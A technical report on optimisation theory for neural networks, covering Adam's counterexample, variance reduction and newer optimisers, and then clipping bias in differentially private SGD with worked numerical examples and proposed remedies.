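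A network can also perform well because it stops at a stationary point that fits the training data imperfectly. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied data in which each answer is a linear function of d inputs plus random noise. A wide network can fit every noisy answer exactly, with zero training loss. They proved that if training starts from very small weights and the number of examples exceeds a threshold on the order of d³ log d, a network of any width instead converges to nearly the same function as ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function. Longer training doesn't change this.

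This happens because early in training, while the weights are tiny, each neuron changes direction much faster than it grows. With enough examples, the neurons turn towards only two directions, one for neurons that add to the output and one for neurons that subtract from it. Each group then acts like a single neuron, and two neurons can't fit thousands of noisy labels.

Boursier and Flammarion trained networks with 10,000 neurons on data with five inputs and found the threshold at about 3,000 examples. With fewer examples, the networks fitted the training data exactly but did much worse on new data than least squares. With more, their test loss was close to the noise level, which no model can beat. The proof assumes infinitely small steps and an artificial distribution of inputs, but the experiments used ordinary SGD and Gaussian inputs, and further runs with GELU or Adam gave similar results.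 These problems are all small, and they leave open whether the same mechanism operates in large models.

In this example, a method guaranteed to find the global minimum of the training loss would have produced a worse model. The example supports the view that the gradient norm is a poor measure of success, but it also counts against using the training loss instead.

### From "not needed" to "uninformative"

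A property can be unnecessary for success and still be evidence of it. Suppose that 50 of 100 training methods have a convergence proof and that 40 of those work well, while 20 of the 50 without a proof work well. A proof is then unnecessary, since 20 methods work well without one, but a method with a proof has an 80% chance of working well, compared with 40% for a method without one.

The fourth statement therefore needs evidence that proofs do not identify the better methods. Two well-known cases suggest this. Variance reduction has better guarantees than SGD but did not train large networks faster, and Adam became a standard optimiser despite a proof that it can fail on a very simple problem.

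### Variance reduction

The error floor in the standard theorem comes from minibatch noise. Variance reduction aims to remove most of this noise without larger batches. Its simplest form, SVRG, saves a copy of the weights, θ̃, usually once per epoch, and computes the full-batch gradient there. Each later step replaces the gradient gᵢ(θ) on a random example i with

gᵢ(θ) − gᵢ(θ̃) + ∇f(θ̃).

For instance, if the example's gradient is 3.1 at the current weights and 3.0 at the saved ones, and the full-batch gradient at the saved weights is 0.5, SVRG uses 3.1 − 3.0 + 0.5 = 0.6. The estimate is still correct on average. For smooth losses that curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, SVRG's error shrinks by a constant factor per epoch, much faster than SGD's.

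The benefit of SVRG depends on how closely the old and new gradients agree. If they have equal variance and correlation ρ, the variance of the SVRG estimate is 2(1 − ρ) times that of the plain gradient. A correlation of 0.95 cuts the variance tenfold, a correlation of 0.5 leaves it unchanged, and a correlation of zero doubles it. An SVRG step takes about three times as much computation as an SGD step, so *On the Ineffectiveness of Variance Reduced Optimization for Deep Learning* (Defazio and Bottou, 2018) estimates that SVRG is worthwhile only if the variance ratio is below 1/3, which requires a correlation above 0.83 under the formula above.

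They measured the ratio on CIFAR-10. For LeNet, an image classifier with 62,000 weights, SVRG cut the variance by a factor of two to four early in training. For ResNet-110 and DenseNet, which each have at least 1.5 million weights, it raised the variance during most of each epoch until the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 150. Saving the weights more often wouldn't have helped, because the variance was already higher than with SGD 11% of the way through an epoch.

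DenseNet's weights moved away from the saved copy much faster than LeNet's, although the two networks had very similar measured curvature. SVRG works best when the weights and the saved copy converge to the same point, because the correction then becomes more and more accurate. If the weights keep moving and the gradient shrinks only slowly, the old correction stays large and is soon only weakly related to the current gradient.

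SVRG trained LeNet slightly faster than SGD, but it was a little slower on DenseNet and on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Turning it on later in training didn't improve the test accuracy of a ResNet-50. Defazio and Bottou also had to adapt SVRG to common training techniques. An image's old and new gradients didn't match unless both were computed with the same random crop and flip, and naively combining SVRG with batch normalisation made training diverge.

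The variance reduction case is good evidence that a faster proven rate doesn't mean faster training. It is weaker evidence against convergence proofs in general, because the theory assumes a smooth loss averaged over a fixed set of examples, and common training recipes break both conditions. Defazio and Bottou saw room for further research, such as combining variance reduction with Adam. They also noted that earlier successes came from small networks on MNIST, so the choice of test was part of the problem.

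### Adam and its counterexample

For each weight, Adam updates its running averages of gradients, m, and of squared gradients, v, as follows:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g,  v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².

It then moves the weight by −ηm/√v. The settings β₁ and β₂ lie between 0 and 1, and larger values make past gradients count for longer. Both settings are unrelated to the stability coefficient β above.

*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) identifies an error in Adam's original convergence proof and gives a simple problem on which Adam fails. A single weight x must stay between −1 and 1, and the loss cycles through Cx, −x and −x, with C above 2. Each cycle's losses add up to (C − 2)x, so the best point is −1. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²), Adam ends up at +1, the worst point in the range.

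The arithmetic is easy to follow for C = 3, where β₂ = 0.1. Once v has settled into its own cycle, the three steps are:

| Gradient | v after the update | Step, in learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.72 | +0.76 |
| −1 | 1.07 | +0.97 |

The total is +0.68, so Adam moves the wrong way. The large gradient raises v, which shrinks its own step, and its contribution to v has mostly decayed by the time the small gradients arrive. SGD would move in the right direction, by −3 + 1 + 1 = −1 times the learning rate per cycle.

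A longer memory solves this problem. With β₂ = 0.95, the same cycle moves the weight by −0.48 learning rates. But Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed settings with β₁ < √β₂, which include the usual ones, Adam fails on some other convex problem. For β₂ = 0.95 and β₁ = 0, one such problem has a gradient of 201 followed by 200 gradients of −1. The large gradient moves the weight by about 4.5 learning rates in the right direction, and the small ones move it by about 79 in the wrong direction.

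They also proposed a remedy, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest v so far instead of the current one. In the three-step example, this gives a total of about −0.35. AMSGrad came with a convergence proof for convex problems and matched or outperformed Adam in preliminary tests. Developers still kept using Adam, including to train the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek language models.

Later theory explains much of this mismatch, which weakens its apparent support for the fourth statement. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026; not the group that measured ResNet-101) pointed out in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* that the counterexample fixes β₁ and β₂ first and then picks a problem on which Adam fails with those values. Practitioners start with a problem and then tune the settings. When the problem is fixed first, Adam converges if β₂ is above a threshold that depends on the problem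 and β₁ < √β₂. It reaches stationary points if every minibatch gradient vanishes wherever the full-batch gradient does, as in a network that fits its data perfectly. Otherwise it reaches only a neighbourhood of them. If β₂ is too small, Adam diverges to infinity on some problems of the same class.

The threshold falls as the batch grows. In the three-step example, a batch that contains all three losses has a constant gradient of 1/3, so Adam moves the right way for any β₂. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise raising β₂ when Adam works badly, especially with small batches, and then trying values of β₁ below √β₂. They cite studies of language-model training in which such changes helped. They also tested 2,500 combinations of settings on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training loss was low for almost any β₁ when β₂ was large, and the error was about 1.4 times as high when both were small.

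The counterexample exposed a real weakness in Adam. Reddi and colleagues studied it because practitioners had already seen Adam-like methods fail where large, informative gradients are rare. Adam's failure on a convex problem was a good reason to check β₂, though not to abandon the method.

### The case against the gradient norm

Gruntkowska and colleagues object to the goal of the theory itself, because a small gradient doesn't guarantee a low loss. Their alternative, the ball proximal point method, moves at each step to the lowest point within a distance t of the current weights. It reaches a global minimum if the loss satisfies a condition called broximal alignment, which has two parts:

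- For any x farther than t from every global minimum, let u be a lowest point within distance t. The angle at u between the lines to x and to one particular global minimum must be at least 90 degrees, so that the step does not overshoot.
- If x is the only lowest point within distance t of itself, x must be a global minimum.

Their example is f(x) = |x| + 10 sin(x), which has a local minimum roughly every 2π. Gradient descent with small steps from x = 20 stops at about 17.2, where the gradient is zero and the loss is 7.2. The ball method with t = 2π goes from 20 to 17.2, then to 10.9, 4.6 and −1.5, the global minimum, where the loss is −8.5. Both runs end at a stationary point, so both would count as successes under a stationarity theorem.

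The drawback is the search inside the ball, which Gruntkowska and colleagues call "generally intractable". The search is easy in one dimension, but in a network the ball has as many dimensions as there are weights. Any loss also satisfies the condition if t is large enough for every ball to contain the global minimum, but then a single search has to solve the whole problem.

The step can be approximated by replacing the loss inside the ball with a linear function, which gives a move of fixed length against the gradient. With a suitable measure of distance, this is Muon, an optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix and updates all the main directions of that matrix equally strongly. But the linear approximation uses only the gradient at the current point, so it gives no information about a lower valley behind a ridge, and the global guarantee no longer applies.

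The proposal also assumes that the global minimum of the training loss is the right target, an assumption that was false for the two-layer networks above. The objection to gradient norms is strongest against using them to judge an individual run. It leaves open whether a proof about gradient norms can help design or choose a method.

### What a convergence proof can still establish

#### Progress on the way

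The proof of the standard theorem first shows that a training step lowers the expected loss by at least a certain amount when the gradient is large. With the earlier values L = 10, s² = 1 and η = 0.01, a gradient norm of 2 guarantees an expected decrease of about 0.02 per step. The proof guarantees some expected decrease whenever the norm is above 0.32. It can therefore guarantee progress even in a run that never gets near a stationary point, because the gradient stays large.

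In practice the theorem covers only part of a run, because its proof requires η ≤ 1/L, which fails once the sharpness rises above 1/η on its way to the edge of stability. The loss may keep falling after that, but the theorem no longer explains why.

#### Usable step sizes

More realistic assumptions about the loss can make the same kind of proof more useful. Shulgin (2026), in *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis, replaced the single smoothness constant L with two constants, Aᵢ and Bᵢ, for each layer i. If gᵢ is the size of the layer's gradient, a change of length t in that layer's weights may change its gradient by at most (Aᵢ + Bᵢgᵢ)t. A step of length t against the gradient then lowers the loss by at least

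tgᵢ − (Aᵢ + Bᵢgᵢ)t²/2,

and this is largest when t = gᵢ/(Aᵢ + Bᵢgᵢ). The proof thus supplies a step length for each layer.

With A = 1 and B = 20, the best step length barely changes when the gradient falls from 5 to 0.5, going from 0.0495 to 0.045. It shrinks substantially only when the gradient falls to about 0.01, where it is 0.008. If A is zero, the best step length is always 1/B. This supports methods such as Muon, which take steps of a fixed length regardless of the gradient's size.

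Shulgin and co-workers measured smoothness while training NanoGPT, a small language model. The two-constant model followed the measurements closely, while a single constant was much less accurate in places. The constants differed strongly between layers, and A was close to zero for several of them. The thesis also predicts that Muon needs smaller steps when it computes its matrix updates less precisely, and experiments with NanoGPT confirmed this. The proofs behind these results still end with a bound on gradient norms, but they are useful in practice for the step lengths they give, which matter even if the run never reaches the guaranteed norm.

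#### Proofs for the optimisers that people use

*Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods* (Ibragimov and Jentzen, 2026) proves that Adam and ten other optimisers converge to a stationary point when they train fully connected networks with smooth activations such as GELU. The proof assumes that the weights stay bounded. It shows that the weights themselves converge, which is a stronger result than the usual bound on an average gradient norm.

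The theorem also differs from ordinary training in assuming full-batch gradients and a learning rate η that falls in proportion to 1/n^ν after n steps, with ν above 3/4 and at most 1. These rates add up to infinity, so the weights can't stop merely because the learning rate shrinks. As the rate falls, the stability threshold 2/η rises without limit, so the edge of stability can't keep the weights moving forever. The theorem is compatible with the ImageNet runs because they used minibatches and learning rates that stayed constant for many epochs.

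The guaranteed convergence is slow. For ν = 0.8, going from 1,000 steps to a million shrinks the bound on the remaining loss gap by a factor of only about five, and the bound's constant factor is unknown. The theorem also doesn't limit the loss at the stationary point. It guarantees that the weights converge under these conditions, but it doesn't help a practitioner choose between Adam and the ten other optimizers.

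#### A check on the target

Convergence analysis can also show that a method is minimising the wrong loss. Shulgin's thesis studies Independent Subnetwork Training, in which several machines train different parts of a network separately and periodically combine them. Each machine computes gradients with parts of the network missing, which differs from computing the full gradient and then dropping some of its entries.

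A version with one weight w and loss ½(w − 1)² shows the effect. At each step, a coin toss doubles the weight or sets it to zero. The method computes the gradient at the altered weight and multiplies it by the same factor, 2 or 0. The result is 2(2w − 1) or 0, with an average of 2w − 1. The average is zero at w = 0.5, but the minimum of the loss is at w = 1. Smaller steps reduce the random movement around 0.5 but don't bring the weight any closer to 1.

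This failure differs from the large gradients at the edge of stability, where much of the gradient reverses from one step to the next and a lower learning rate usually reduces the loss. Here the true gradient at 0.5 is always −0.5, and following it would reduce the loss from 0.125 to zero. Measuring the gradient norm alone can't distinguish the two cases, but analyzing the average update can.

Whether the shifted end point is a defect depends on how the user will run the model. The thesis shows that a closely related method minimises the average loss over the random alterations. In the example, this average is w² − w + ½, which is lowest at w = 0.5. This weight is best for a model that will run with parts switched off at random, but wrong for a user who wants the whole network.

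## How gradient clipping shifts where private training ends up

Clipping bias, the gap between the average clipped gradient and the true average gradient, can also make DP-SGD settle around a point that isn't stationary. Apart from random movement from the privacy noise, DP-SGD settles where the clipped gradients average to zero, and the unclipped gradients may not average to zero there.

### A worked example

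Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single weight x and three data points, −3, −3 and 9. The loss on a data point a is ½(x − a)², so its gradient is x − a. The average gradient is x − 1, so the training loss is lowest at x = 1, the mean of the data, where it equals 16.

Suppose the clipping threshold C is 1. At x = 1 the three gradients are 4, 4 and −8, and clipping turns them into 1, 1 and −1. Their average is 1/3 instead of zero, so the next step moves x left, away from the optimum. The clipped gradients are the same everywhere between −2 and 8, so with a learning rate of 0.1, x moves left by about 0.033 per step and reaches −2 after 90 steps.

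Once x falls below −2, the gradients on the two data points at −3 are shorter than 1, so clipping no longer changes them. The third gradient is still clipped to −1. The three sum to zero when 2(x + 3) = 1, at x = −2.5. The true gradient there is −3.5 and the loss is 22.1, so a run that starts at the optimum ends up with a higher loss.

Neither a smaller learning rate nor a larger batch helps. At a learning rate of 0.01, the weight takes 900 steps to reach −2, but it then settles at the same point.

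For any threshold up to 8, the same balance gives 2(x + 3) = C, and the resting point is −3 + C/2.

| Threshold C | Resting point | True gradient | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.95 | −3.95 | 23.8 |
| 1 | −2.5 | −3.5 | 22.1 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | 18 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 16 |

At C = 8 the bias disappears because no gradient at the optimum has a norm above 8. As C shrinks, the resting point moves from the mean of the data, 1, towards the median, −3. When C is tiny, clipping gives nearly every data point's gradient the same size, so the resting point has about as many data points on one side as on the other.

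Clipped descent in this example minimises a different loss, which is quadratic for data points within C of x and linear for points farther away. Statisticians call this the Huber loss and use it to limit the influence of outliers. If the 9 were a recording error, −2.5 would be a better answer than 1, but if it were a correct record of an unusual case, clipping would have mostly ignored that case.

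A second example from Chen and colleagues has two data points, −3 and 3, and again a threshold of 1. The loss is lowest at 0, where it is 4.5. For any weight x between −2 and 2, one gradient is at least 1 and the other is at most −1, so the clipped gradients are 1 and −1 and cancel exactly. Without noise, the weight therefore stays wherever it is in this interval. A run that enters the interval from the right stops near 2, where the true gradient is 2 and the loss is 6.5. With privacy noise, the weight moves at random within the interval, with no tendency to move towards 0.

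### When the gradients are symmetric

In the second example, the clipped gradients do cancel at the true optimum, because the data lie symmetrically around it. Chen and colleagues generalised this to cases where the difference ξ between a per-example gradient and the full-batch gradient is symmetric, meaning that ξ and −ξ are equally likely. At a stationary point, each clipped gradient then has an equally likely opposite, so the average is zero.

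Away from a stationary point, symmetry guarantees that the clipped average never points against the full-batch gradient. Suppose two examples have gradients (1, 3) and (1, −3), so the full-batch gradient is (1, 0). Clipping each to length 1 gives (0.32, 0.95) and (0.32, −0.95), which average to (0.32, 0). This average points in the same direction as the full-batch gradient but is about a third as long.

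Progress depends on p, the probability that the gradient noise ξ is shorter than C/4. If the full-batch gradient norm is at most ¾C, the expected inner product of the clipped gradient with the full-batch gradient is at least p‖∇f‖². For larger norms, it is at least ¾pC‖∇f‖. An argument like the proof of the standard theorem shows that the average of this inner product over T steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. The argument needs no limit on the noise, since a clipped gradient is never longer than C. The gradient norm therefore goes to zero as long as p stays above some positive number.

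In the second example p is zero, because ξ always has length 3 and C/4 is 0.25. Symmetry alone therefore prevents steps in the wrong direction but doesn't guarantee movement.

If the gradients are not symmetric, the guarantee contains an extra term that measures how far their distribution is from a symmetric one. This asymmetry can be harmless. In the first example, the clipped average and the true gradient are both positive at x = 5, so clipped descent moves towards the optimum. It moves away from the optimum only between −2.5 and 1.

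To test whether real gradients are symmetric, Chen and colleagues trained small image classifiers with DP-SGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a clipping threshold of C = 1 and a noise multiplier of 1.1. They plotted the per-example gradients projected onto random two-dimensional planes. The distributions were lopsided before training and became more symmetric over the epochs. The angles between per-example gradients and the full-batch gradient were also spread about evenly around 90 degrees. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since a few two-dimensional projections can't establish symmetry in a space with thousands of dimensions or more. Chen and colleagues also noted that earlier work on recurrent language models had found a threshold of about 10 to work best, and suggested that gradients may be less symmetric in some kinds of network.

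### An error floor that smaller steps cannot remove

Many early analyses of DP-SGD avoided the problem by assuming a threshold larger than the norm of any per-example gradient, so that clipping never took effect. Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, analysed any threshold without assuming symmetry. They assumed only that the average of ‖ξ‖², the squared distance between a per-example gradient and the full-batch gradient, is at most s² at every setting of the weights, so s is roughly the typical distance. They call this quantity σ, but this report uses σ for the noise multiplier.

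Suppose the loss is L-smooth and the learning rate η is at most 1/(9L). Let F be the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. For SGD that clips each example's gradient, without privacy noise, the smallest expected gradient norm over T steps is then at most a constant times

min(s, s²/C) + s√(ηL) + √(F/(ηT)) + F/(ηTC).

A small enough learning rate and a long enough run make the last three terms arbitrarily small. The first term, min(σ, σ²/c) in the original notation, depends on neither, so it is an error floor.

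Clipping affects only examples whose gradients are longer than C. Near a stationary point, if C is well above s, the share of such examples is at most of order s²/C². Shortening their gradients by a length of order C moves the average by about s²/C, which explains the factor s²/C. If C is below s, clipping can affect most examples, and the floor is of order s.

Koloskova and colleagues also proved that a better analysis cannot remove the floor. For any threshold up to 2s, there is a smooth loss on which every resting point has a gradient norm of at least s/12. For a larger threshold C, the lower bound is s²/(6C).

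In the first example above, s is about 5.7, and a threshold of 8 removes the bias. If about 85% of the data points are instead at 0 and 15% at 16, s is still about 5.7, but with a threshold of 8 the weight settles at about 1.4 instead of the mean, 2.4, so the gradient norm there is about 1. A higher threshold would remove this bias, but rarer and more distant points could then cause the same problem. Because s limits only an average, knowing it isn't enough to guarantee that a particular threshold is high enough. If ξ has a known maximum length, a threshold above that maximum leaves no bias.

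The floor comes from clipping examples separately. Clipping the exact full-batch gradient changes only the length of the step. Koloskova and colleagues proved that gradient descent with this kind of clipping still reaches stationary points, and that clipping slows it by at most a constant factor if the threshold is above the target gradient norm. DP-SGD can't clip this way because its privacy guarantee requires a limit on each example's contribution.

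For DP-SGD, they found the same floor, plus terms for the privacy noise. A larger batch reduces the sampling noise term but not the floor. They also compared SGD with and without clipping, adding no privacy noise, on a quadratic loss with lopsided noise and on logistic regression with a small standard dataset. Smaller steps led to a smaller gradient norm only without clipping.

In *Differentially Private Deep Learning with ModelMix*, Xiao, Wan and Devadas (2022) assumed instead that the per-example gradients concentrate around their average. They too identified sampling noise as the key factor in clipped DP-SGD, and concluded that clipping individual gradients can make training unstable and sensitive to its settings.

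The floor can be very high for a real network. The ImageNet estimates given earlier imply that s was roughly 50 for ResNet-101. With a clipping threshold of 1, the worst-case gradient norm is then at least s/12, or about 4, compared with about 0.7 in ordinary training. Guaranteeing a norm of 0.7 for every loss with this much noise would require a threshold in the hundreds or thousands. A real run may do far better than the worst case because of the shape of its gradient distribution, which the bound does not take into account.

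### Results from 2025 on fixed thresholds

Two papers from 2025 studied training with a fixed clipping threshold. *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* (Vatan Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues, 2025) allows gradient noise ξ with heavy tails, meaning extreme values are common enough that the variance may be infinite. The analysis requires only that the average of ‖ξ‖^α is finite for some α above 1 and at most 2. Its guarantee holds with high probability for a single run, whereas Koloskova and colleagues bounded an average over many runs.

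Earlier high-probability guarantees for such noise used a clipping threshold that grows with the number of steps K. For convex losses, the loss then converges to its minimum at a rate of K^(−(α−1)/α), but the privacy noise must grow with the threshold. With a fixed threshold, Vatan Khah and colleagues obtained the faster rate K^(−1/2), but only to a neighbourhood of the minimum. For α = 1.5, a thousand times as many steps would shrink the error tenfold at the old rate and about 32-fold at the new one, until the run reaches the neighbourhood.

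The size of the neighbourhood depends on a trade-off between clipping bias and privacy noise. When the clipping threshold C is above a certain size, the main term from clipping bias shrinks in proportion to 1/C^(α−1), while the main term from privacy noise grows in proportion to C. With α = 1.5, quadrupling C halves the bias term and quadruples the noise term. Vatan Khah and colleagues derived thresholds that balance the two. These thresholds fall as the number of weights grows or the privacy guarantee becomes stricter, which is one theoretical reason to use small thresholds in large private models. They also proved a version for non-convex losses, which bounds the gradient norm.

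*Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Methods* (Mukherjee and Liu, 2025) states that if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable speed, the smallest gradient norm so far goes to zero with probability 1, even with a fixed clipping threshold. This doesn't contradict the error floor, because the result assumes that when every per-example gradient is rescaled to length 1, their average has a component of at least some fixed size D along the full-batch gradient.

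The first example violates this assumption. Between −3 and 1, the rescaled gradients are 1, 1 and −1, which average 1/3, while the true gradient is negative. The assumption therefore excludes the kind of data for which clipping bias is worst.

The proof also has a gap, because it treats the gradients too short to be clipped as if they averaged to the full-batch gradient, which need not be true. Suppose that 10% of the per-example gradients are 10, 50% are 0.1 and 40% are −1. Their average is 0.65 and their signs average 0.2, so the stated assumption holds at this point with D = 0.2. But with a threshold of 1, the clipped gradients average −0.25, so the next step goes in the opposite direction from a full-batch gradient step. The proof therefore needs a stronger assumption.

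The convergence result is also limited in practice because it applies to an endless run, while Mukherjee and Liu state the privacy guarantee for a single update. With a fixed amount of noise per step, the total privacy loss of an endless run grows without limit.

### Why small thresholds often work best

The theory so far suggests choosing a high threshold to reduce the bias, but practitioners usually get better results with a low one. *Automatic Clipping* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) collects examples from earlier work. A threshold of 0.1 worked best for fine-tuning the language models GPT-2 and RoBERTa on six text datasets. The best private results on CIFAR-10 also used 0.1, and those on ImageNet used 1.

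With such thresholds, clipping shortened every per-example gradient at every step in the GPT-2 text generation experiments. In several classification tasks with language models, it shortened between 20% and 60% of the gradients on average.

The symmetry theorem can't explain the GPT-2 result. If every per-example gradient is longer than C and the full-batch gradient norm is at most ¾C, then every ξ is longer than C/4. In that case p is zero, and the theorem doesn't guarantee any progress.

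DP-SGD adds noise in proportion to the clipping threshold C, so a lower threshold means less noise. Suppose every per-example gradient has length 0.5. With C = 1, clipping does nothing, and the noise on the summed gradient has a standard deviation of σ per coordinate. With C = 0.5, clipping still does nothing, but the noise is half as large. With C = 0.1, the gradients and the noise are both five times smaller than with C = 0.5, so their ratio stays the same. Lowering the threshold therefore improves the ratio of gradient to noise until the threshold reaches the typical gradient length, and below that it changes only the overall scale.

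When clipping shortens every gradient, halving the clipping threshold C in DP-SGD has the same effect as halving the learning rate. In DP-Adam, changing C then has almost no effect, because Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. The GPT-2 experiments used DP-AdamW, and their results were nearly identical across the smallest thresholds. The finding that 0.1 works best is therefore partly because any sufficiently small threshold works about equally well.

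A ResNet-18 trained privately on ImageNet reached 45% accuracy with its best clipping threshold, 31% with twice that threshold and 0.1% with four times that threshold, all at the same learning rate. Bu and colleagues report a similar drop without any privacy noise. Given the link between the threshold and the learning rate, at least part of the drop may come from steps that are too long, which a lower learning rate could correct.

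Bu and colleagues also argued that, for a given amount of noise, it is best to rescale every per-example gradient to the same length C. Among all ways of rescaling the gradients to length C or less, this gives the sum with the largest inner product with the full-batch gradient. The argument holds only if every per-example gradient points at least partly in the direction of the full-batch gradient. In the networks that Chen and colleagues measured, about half of the per-example gradients pointed partly against it, so the argument does not apply exactly to those networks.

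Finally, the error floor limits how small the gradient norm can get in a run of any length, whereas most of these experiments fine-tuned a pretrained model for a short time and scored it by accuracy or by the quality of its text. A short run can end with a good score before the shifted resting point has much effect, so the success of small thresholds in these runs doesn't show that the bias is small.

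### Remedies and what they cost

#### Automatic clipping

Since small thresholds make clipping almost the same as rescaling, Bu and colleagues removed the threshold altogether. Their method, automatic clipping, replaces each per-example gradient g with

g/(‖g‖ + γ),

where the stability constant γ is a small positive number, 0.01 by default. The result is always shorter than 1, so the privacy guarantee is the same as for ordinary clipping with C = 1.

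Without the constant γ, every gradient would have length 1, so short gradients would count as much as long ones. In the second example above, the two gradients would cancel everywhere between −3 and 3. With γ = 0.01, the gradients at x = 1 change from 4 and −2 to 0.9975 and −0.9950. Their average is about 0.001, which still pulls towards the optimum but is about 800 times weaker than the true gradient. With γ = 1, the average would be about 0.07. Bu and colleagues found that a small γ speeds up early training and a larger one speeds up late training.

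With automatic clipping, the gradient norm provably goes to zero at the same rate as for ordinary SGD when the gradient noise is symmetric. Without symmetry, automatic clipping can have more bias than a fixed threshold. In the first example, training with automatic clipping and γ = 0.01 ends at −2.99, almost exactly the median, compared with −2.5 for a fixed threshold of 1.

In practice, the method performed about as well as ordinary clipping or slightly better. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, with a pretrained image model, it reached 92.70% accuracy, against 92.44% for ordinary clipping and 94.42% for training without privacy. For GPT-2 fine-tuned to write restaurant descriptions, its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human-written texts, was 63.6 against 63.2 for ordinary clipping at ε = 8, but 61.3 against 61.5 at ε = 3. The main advantage is convenience, because developers can search only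 over learning rates instead of combinations of learning rate and threshold, which can cut the computation needed for tuning about fivefold.

#### Error feedback

A second approach keeps a record of what clipping removed and adds it back later. Zhang, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private SGD without Clipping Bias*, who are not the group that measured ResNet-101, called their version DiceSGD. Each step works as follows, where e is the record, which starts at zero:

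1. Clip each per-example gradient to length C₁ and average the results.
2. Clip e to length C₂ and add it to the average. Call the sum v.
3. Add privacy noise to v and take a step against the result.
4. Add the unclipped average gradient to e and subtract v.

At a resting point, v must average zero, or the weights would move. The average gradient must then also be zero, or e would keep changing. DiceSGD can therefore rest only at stationary points. In the first example with C₁ = C₂ = 1, the clipped gradients still average 1/3 at x = 1, but e settles at −1/3, which cancels that average.

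The method has two drawbacks. First, the record e depends on all the earlier data, so it can carry one person's influence from step to step. Zhang and colleagues compensate by increasing the privacy noise by a constant factor. Second, the record has no noise added, so it must stay inside the training system. With DP-SGD, developers can publish every intermediate noisy update, but publishing a DiceSGD checkpoint that contains e would break the privacy guarantee.

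The convergence theorem requires C₂ to be at least three times C₁, plus a term for the gradient noise. The best results in experiments mostly came from C₂ = C₁, which the theorem does not cover. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer at ε = 2:

| Dataset | Threshold | DP-SGD | DiceSGD | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 95.2% | 97.4% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 94.5% | 97.5% | 99.0% |
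| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 79.0% | 86.3% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 78.9% | 86.5% | 92.0% |

Both methods used an Adam-style update. On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, DiceSGD closed more than half of the gap to non-private training.

The evidence from language is weaker. For GPT-2 on the restaurant descriptions at ε = 8, DiceSGD raised the BLEU score from 56.8 to 62.6. But the baseline used a clipping threshold of 1, and Bu and colleagues reported 63.2 for ordinary clipping with the same task and ε. The set-ups may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that much of DiceSGD's advantage came from a poorly chosen threshold in the baseline.

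#### Noise before clipping

Chen and colleagues proposed adding Gaussian noise to each per-example gradient before clipping it, as well as the usual privacy noise afterwards. The early noise makes the distribution of the gradients more symmetric. The clipping bias shrinks in proportion to s²/k², where k is the standard deviation of the early noise per coordinate. In the first example, noise with k = 10 moves the resting point from −2.5 to about 0.8, close to the optimum at 1.

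The early noise provides no privacy by itself, and it makes each step more random, so training needs more steps. The slowdown could be severe in large models, because the guaranteed progress per step is proportional to the probability that the added noise vector is shorter than C/4. With a million weights, k = 1 and C = 1, that vector has a length of about 1,000, so the probability is practically zero. In Chen and colleagues' tests on their two examples and a ten-dimensional problem with 10,000 data points, the method brought the weights close to the optimum all three times, while DP-SGD settled elsewhere.

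#### Thresholds that follow the gradients

Developers can set the threshold at a quantile of the current gradient lengths, such as the median, instead of fixing it. Earlier work on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model, found that estimating the quantile privately uses little extra privacy budget, and that the method often beats a carefully tuned fixed threshold. *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (Shulgin and Richtárik, 2024) found that a fixed quantile also leaves a bias that smaller steps can't remove. If the method leaves a fraction q of the gradients unclipped and the noise has finite variance, the paper's bound on the squared gradient norm has a floor proportional to (1 − q)s².

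The bias goes away if the quantile q rises towards 1 while the learning rate falls. Shulgin and Richtárik derived a schedule in which 1 − q shrinks as t^(−1/3) and the learning rate as t^(−2/3), where t is the step number. Over T steps, the squared gradient norm then shrinks roughly as T^(−1/3) instead of the usual T^(−1/2), so halving the gradient norm takes about 64 times as many steps, compared with 16 for ordinary SGD. Raising the quantile also raises the threshold relative to the gradients, which increases the privacy noise. The analysis assumes that the exact quantile is known at every step, but a real private system can only estimate it.

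#### Limiting the weights instead

*DP-SGD with weight clipping* (Barczewski and Ramon, 2023) avoids clipping gradients by limiting the size of the weights. If every layer's weights are bounded, each layer can amplify a signal only by a limited factor, so the chain rule limits the length of any per-example gradient relative to the size of the layer's inputs. The noise can be scaled to this limit, and calculating it uses no extra privacy budget because it depends only on the current weights, which are already private.

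The method works only with losses and layers whose slopes have a known upper bound. Cross-entropy and ReLU qualify, but normalisation layers must be changed to divide by the spread of their inputs only when that spread is above 1. The limit is also a worst case that multiplies from layer to layer. If ten layers could each amplify a signal by a factor of 1.5, the limit would grow by a factor of about 58, and the noise would grow with it, even if no real example came close to the limit.

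Barczewski and Ramon report better results than existing methods on various popular datasets. However, limiting the weights does not guarantee a small gradient norm. If the loss is lowest outside the permitted range, training ends at the edge of the range, where the gradient can be large.

### Who loses accuracy

Clipping bias affects some data points more than others. In the first example, the two points at −3 each have a loss of 8 at the optimum, and the point at 9 has a loss of 32. At the resting point for C = 1, the loss of the first two falls to 0.125 each, while the loss of the third more than doubles, to 66.1. The average loss rises by 6.1 because the decrease for the majority offsets only part of the much larger increase for the minority.

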